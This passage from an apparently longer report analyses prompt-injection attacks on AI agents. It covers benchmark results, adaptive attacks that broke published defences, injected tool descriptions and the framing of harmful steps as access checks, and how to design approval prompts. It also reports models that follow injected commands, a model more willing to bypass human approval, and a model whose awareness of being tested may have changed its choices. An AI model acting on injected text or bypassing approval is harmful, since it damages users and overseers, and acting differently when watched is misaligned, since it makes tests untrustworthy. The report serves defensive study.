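Supporters can also cite a steep fall in measured attack rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for that late-2025 model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, but the attacker succeeded in 33.6 per cent of cases with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. Rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92 per cent.

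In September 2026, Anthropic published newer Gray Swan results in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. The attacker succeeded in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt, 0.7 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with 15. The test used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in 37 scenarios that covered coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The attacks differed from those in the earlier test, so progress can't be measured exactly from the two sets of figures, but the change is large.

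The strongest of the other companies' models in the same comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2 per cent of cases within 15 attempts, and most of the others failed in 24 to 53 per cent. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, with whatever extra safeguards those services included. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

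That article appeared in July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

### When the attacker adapts

A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks may only show that a defence stops those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). They broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

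In the automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to produce new ones. Some versions used reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm, in which a language model suggested the changes. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario they were given.

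Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. One successful attack presented the attacker's actions as an access check that the agent had to complete before continuing with the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because the model treats the harmful steps as part of the request.

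The 12 defences also included several that train the model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 was robust. But they gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail rather than how much effort breaking it would take. They also tested each defence separately, on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. These results don't apply to a fixed check outside the model, such as ScopeGate.

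Developers have since begun testing their own models this way. Anthropic cites the study and reports results for Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the test scenarios. The table combines these results with those from the browser tests. All figures are for models that reason before they answer. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

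| Setting and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 |
| Coding, newer version of Shade | 200 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 |
| The same, with probes | 200 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen, Shade | 200 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
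| Browser, attacks written against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 |
| The same, with auto mode | 10 | 0%, 0 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Opus 5 did not change between the first two rows. Gray Swan trained the newer attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. So the "least prompt injectable" model in July could not reliably resist this attacker in September.

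Anthropic describes the coding test as highly permissive, because real attackers risk detection with each attempt and usually don't know the system they are attacking. This is a fair reason not to read 90.93 per cent as a forecast. It is a weaker reason for widely sold products, since an attacker can buy the same coding agent and practise on it unseen, though without the victim's files and instructions.

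Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity content divert some requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the newer Shade's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifiers may have diverted the most effective attacks. A customer gets both models together, so 56.87 per cent is the relevant figure for this test.

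The probes in the table inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks tool calls it judges dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Both layers help, but they depend on learned judgments, and in Sharma and colleagues' test, auto mode allowed some calls that served an attacker. The browser result was therefore zero partly because the model rarely proposed such calls and nobody had adapted the attacks to auto mode.

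The table no longer describes Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controlled some of the text that a legitimate tool returns. In most of the tests in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker runs a tool server and can write anything in its tools' names, descriptions, arguments and results. The benchmark combines 65 ordinary tasks with 405 malicious tools and six harmful goals, such as changing stored data, to make 2,000 attack instances. The researchers tested ten models, using tools that actually run through MCP.

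On average, 40.35 per cent of attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models were generally more vulnerable. The table lists all ten models by how many of the user's tasks they completed under attack. Its last two columns give success rates for two of the 12 attack types.

| Model | User's tasks completed | All attacks | Command in a tool's description | Tool result that imitates the user |
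|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 60.9% | 18.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 37.2% | 48.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.9% | 52.5% | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.0% | 58.6% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 47.2% | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.5% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 19.7% | 4.9% | 35.1% |
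| Qwen3 30B | 32.5% | 27.1% | 2.1% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 30.3% | 52.5% | 7.5% |

The first two columns of figures do correlate, at about 0.8. Part of the explanation is that the attacker's goal also requires tool calls, so a model that is bad at using tools will often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest attack rate, but it completed only a third of its ordinary tasks, so the low rate is poor evidence of caution.

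GPT-5 is an exception to the pattern. It completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, with a much lower attack rate. It almost never followed commands in a tool result that imitated the user, but it followed commands in tool descriptions about half the time. Training it to rank instructions by source could explain both results, because the benchmark puts tool descriptions in the system prompt with the operator's instructions. A model trained to give that part of the context priority will also give priority to whatever a tool server writes there. The remedy is for a person to approve tool descriptions, and every later change to them, before they reach the model.

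In tests from 2026, stronger models were more vulnerable in some settings and less vulnerable in others. In Mellafe Zuvic's sweep of 27 models, the flagships attempted the forbidden action less often than the cheaper models. Anthropic's results vary by setting. Against the newer Shade, Claude Opus 5 had an attack rate of 90.93 per cent, compared with 19.47 for the smaller Sonnet 5. When the models operated a computer through its screen, Sonnet 5 did worse, at 2.25 per cent compared with 0.18 for Opus 5. A team choosing a model therefore needs results for its own kind of agent and can't infer them from the model's price or general ability.

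Zhang and colleagues also tried a separate classifier that looks for risky tool interactions. It cut the average attack rate from 40.35 to 28.69 per cent, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 56.50 to 48.91 per cent.

### Reading a test result

A small failure rate matters more when an agent meets many attacks. If each exposure to a hostile text has probability p of causing a failure, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n exposures is

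1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 exposures is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An agent that reads one hostile message a week would reach 100 exposures in about two years, while one that reads a public support mailbox could do so in a day.

Repeated attacks are not independent in practice. If they were, the 4.7 per cent success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.5 would rise to 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. Attacks probably fail almost every time in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. A company's agent may be closer to either kind, so a benchmark average is not a good estimate of the risk to one agent.

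The other sum concerns tests with no failures. Suppose an agent passes 100 random trials. The largest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent. A convenient approximation is to divide three by the number of trials. For the 110 browser scenarios that auto mode passed, this gives 2.7 per cent. Counting all 1,100 attempts would give 0.27 per cent, but ten attempts in the same scenario have too much in common to count as ten separate trials.

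Both limits hold only for inputs like those tested, and an attack success rate of zero in one setting may be a poor guide to the rate in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, about one attempt in six succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6 per cent of cases.

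A measured success rate also depends on the set of attacks used, so it can't be interpreted without knowing that set. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's benchmark attacks succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases against Opus 5 in July and in 4.8 per cent in September. Between the two tests, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the September test included fallbacks to the older model.

Tests also differ in what they count. An attempt rate includes calls that something else blocked, while a rate of completed harm leaves them out. An auditor needs both rates. If a model attempts the payment in half the trials and a gateway blocks every attempt, no money is lost, but the company is relying entirely on the gateway to stop those payments.

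A test of completed harm should inspect the affected system, not the agent's description of what it did. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the stored data had changed, and Baig and colleagues used the tool server's log. A grader who looked only for words of caution could have missed the hotel agent's leak, because that agent asked about clearance. The MCP benchmark uses a looser standard for the user's tasks, counting a task as complete if the agent called the right tools, even if the answer was wrong.

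An average can also combine very different harms. The most successful attack in the MCP benchmark, at 76.5 per cent, used a tool that got the agent to supply an unnecessary argument, such as the name of the language model. Leaking a model's name is trivial compared with altering a file, but both count as one success. The benchmark's overall score multiplies the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed, so completing more tasks can offset successful attacks, even though it does nothing to reduce the harm from a stolen database. GPT-5 came first although more than a third of attacks on it succeeded.

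Reported model settings may be wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used models that reasoned before they answered. Reasoning can make a large difference to the attack rate. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, the rate was 0.18 per cent with reasoning and 3.57 per cent without it.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's general behaviour audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had affected one of its choices. These were not injection tests, and the size and direction of the effect are unknown. But this is another reason to run some trials inside the real application, with mock services behind the tools.

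Injection tests don't cover cases where the user is the one misusing the agent. Opus 5.5 resists injected instructions at least as well as Opus 5, but Anthropic found that it refused users' malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5. An employee who wants the salary table could tell the assistant that the head of personnel has approved the request, and only the permission records can establish whether that is true.

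### What the user's approval adds

In that example, asking the employee to approve the query would add no protection, because she is the one who wants it. An approval protects a resource only if it comes from someone who has a right to that resource. The wholesaler should therefore ask the finance manager to approve a payment, even when the sales assistant started the task.

The prompt must also contain what she needs for the decision. A message such as "Allow the agent to use the payment tool?" looks the same for a genuine invoice and a forged one. A useful prompt for the forged invoice would show her:

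- the action: pay €4,800 now, with no way to recall it
- the recipient: an account ending in 0199, which is not in the supplier records
- the origin of the account number: an invoice that arrived on Tuesday from a new address
- the request it belongs to: "Pay the invoices that are due"

The runtime should fill in the details on the approval screen from the tool call and the company's records. If the model writes the explanation, a hostile invoice can influence it, so the manager may read, for example, that a supplier has changed banks. Her approval should apply only to the values on the screen, so the software should ask again if the amount or account changes. An "Always allow" option approves values that nobody has seen yet.

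Even a good approval prompt can't show everything. In the GitHub attack, reading a private repository and opening a pull request were both normal actions for a coding agent. The user could have caught the leak only by reading the proposed text and realising where it came from.

People also stop paying attention to approval prompts. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is hostile, the user will see a hostile request about once every 25 working days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. Invariant Labs observed that many Claude Desktop users turn the prompts off.

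The experiments on agent permissions described earlier mostly used simulated or assumed approvals, so they don't measure how often a real person notices an attack. A designer can still calculate how much different levels of attention would help. If a model fails in 1 per cent of exposures and the user catches half of those failures, the chance of at least one loss in 100 exposures falls from 63 to 39 per cent. If the user catches nine out of ten, it falls to about 10 per cent. These figures hold only if the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which is optimistic, because a text that presents a harmful step as a routine check may well convince both.

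This is a reason to ask the user rarely. Fixed rules can allow harmless reads and refuse payments to unknown accounts without asking anyone, so the manager decides only the few cases where her knowledge matters, such as when a supplier really has changed banks. Anthropic took a different approach in Claude Code and made auto mode the default, so a classifier decides on many calls that a person would otherwise have had to approve. This avoids fatigue, but the classifier cannot phone the supplier to confirm a change of bank.

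The software must enforce the approval outside the model. Anthropic's audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval. The approval screen also needs protection from other programs. In Weizman's attack on Claude Dispatch, a browser extension clicked the "Allow" buttons itself. For large payments, the wholesaler could ask for confirmation on a separate device that neither the agent nor the browser controls.

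MCP also lets a tool server ask the user a question during a call, a feature called elicitation. The server sends a message and a description of the answer it needs. The host application shows these to the user, who can accept, decline or dismiss the request, and then sends the response back to the server. This suits a payment service, because the server can look up the recipient in its own records and show the details it is about to use. Because the July 2026 revision has no protocol-level session, the server should check that the values it acts on are the ones the user saw.

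Elicitation depends on both the server and the client being trustworthy. A malicious server can send a misleading question, and an answer from the client doesn't prove that a person gave it. For an action with serious consequences, the server may need the user to log in and confirm on the server's own website.

A refusal can also help detect an attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. An approval prompt that the finance manager declines may do the same. If the runtime records the refusal with the text the agent had just read, the security team can look for the same sender in other mailboxes before a later version of the message succeeds.
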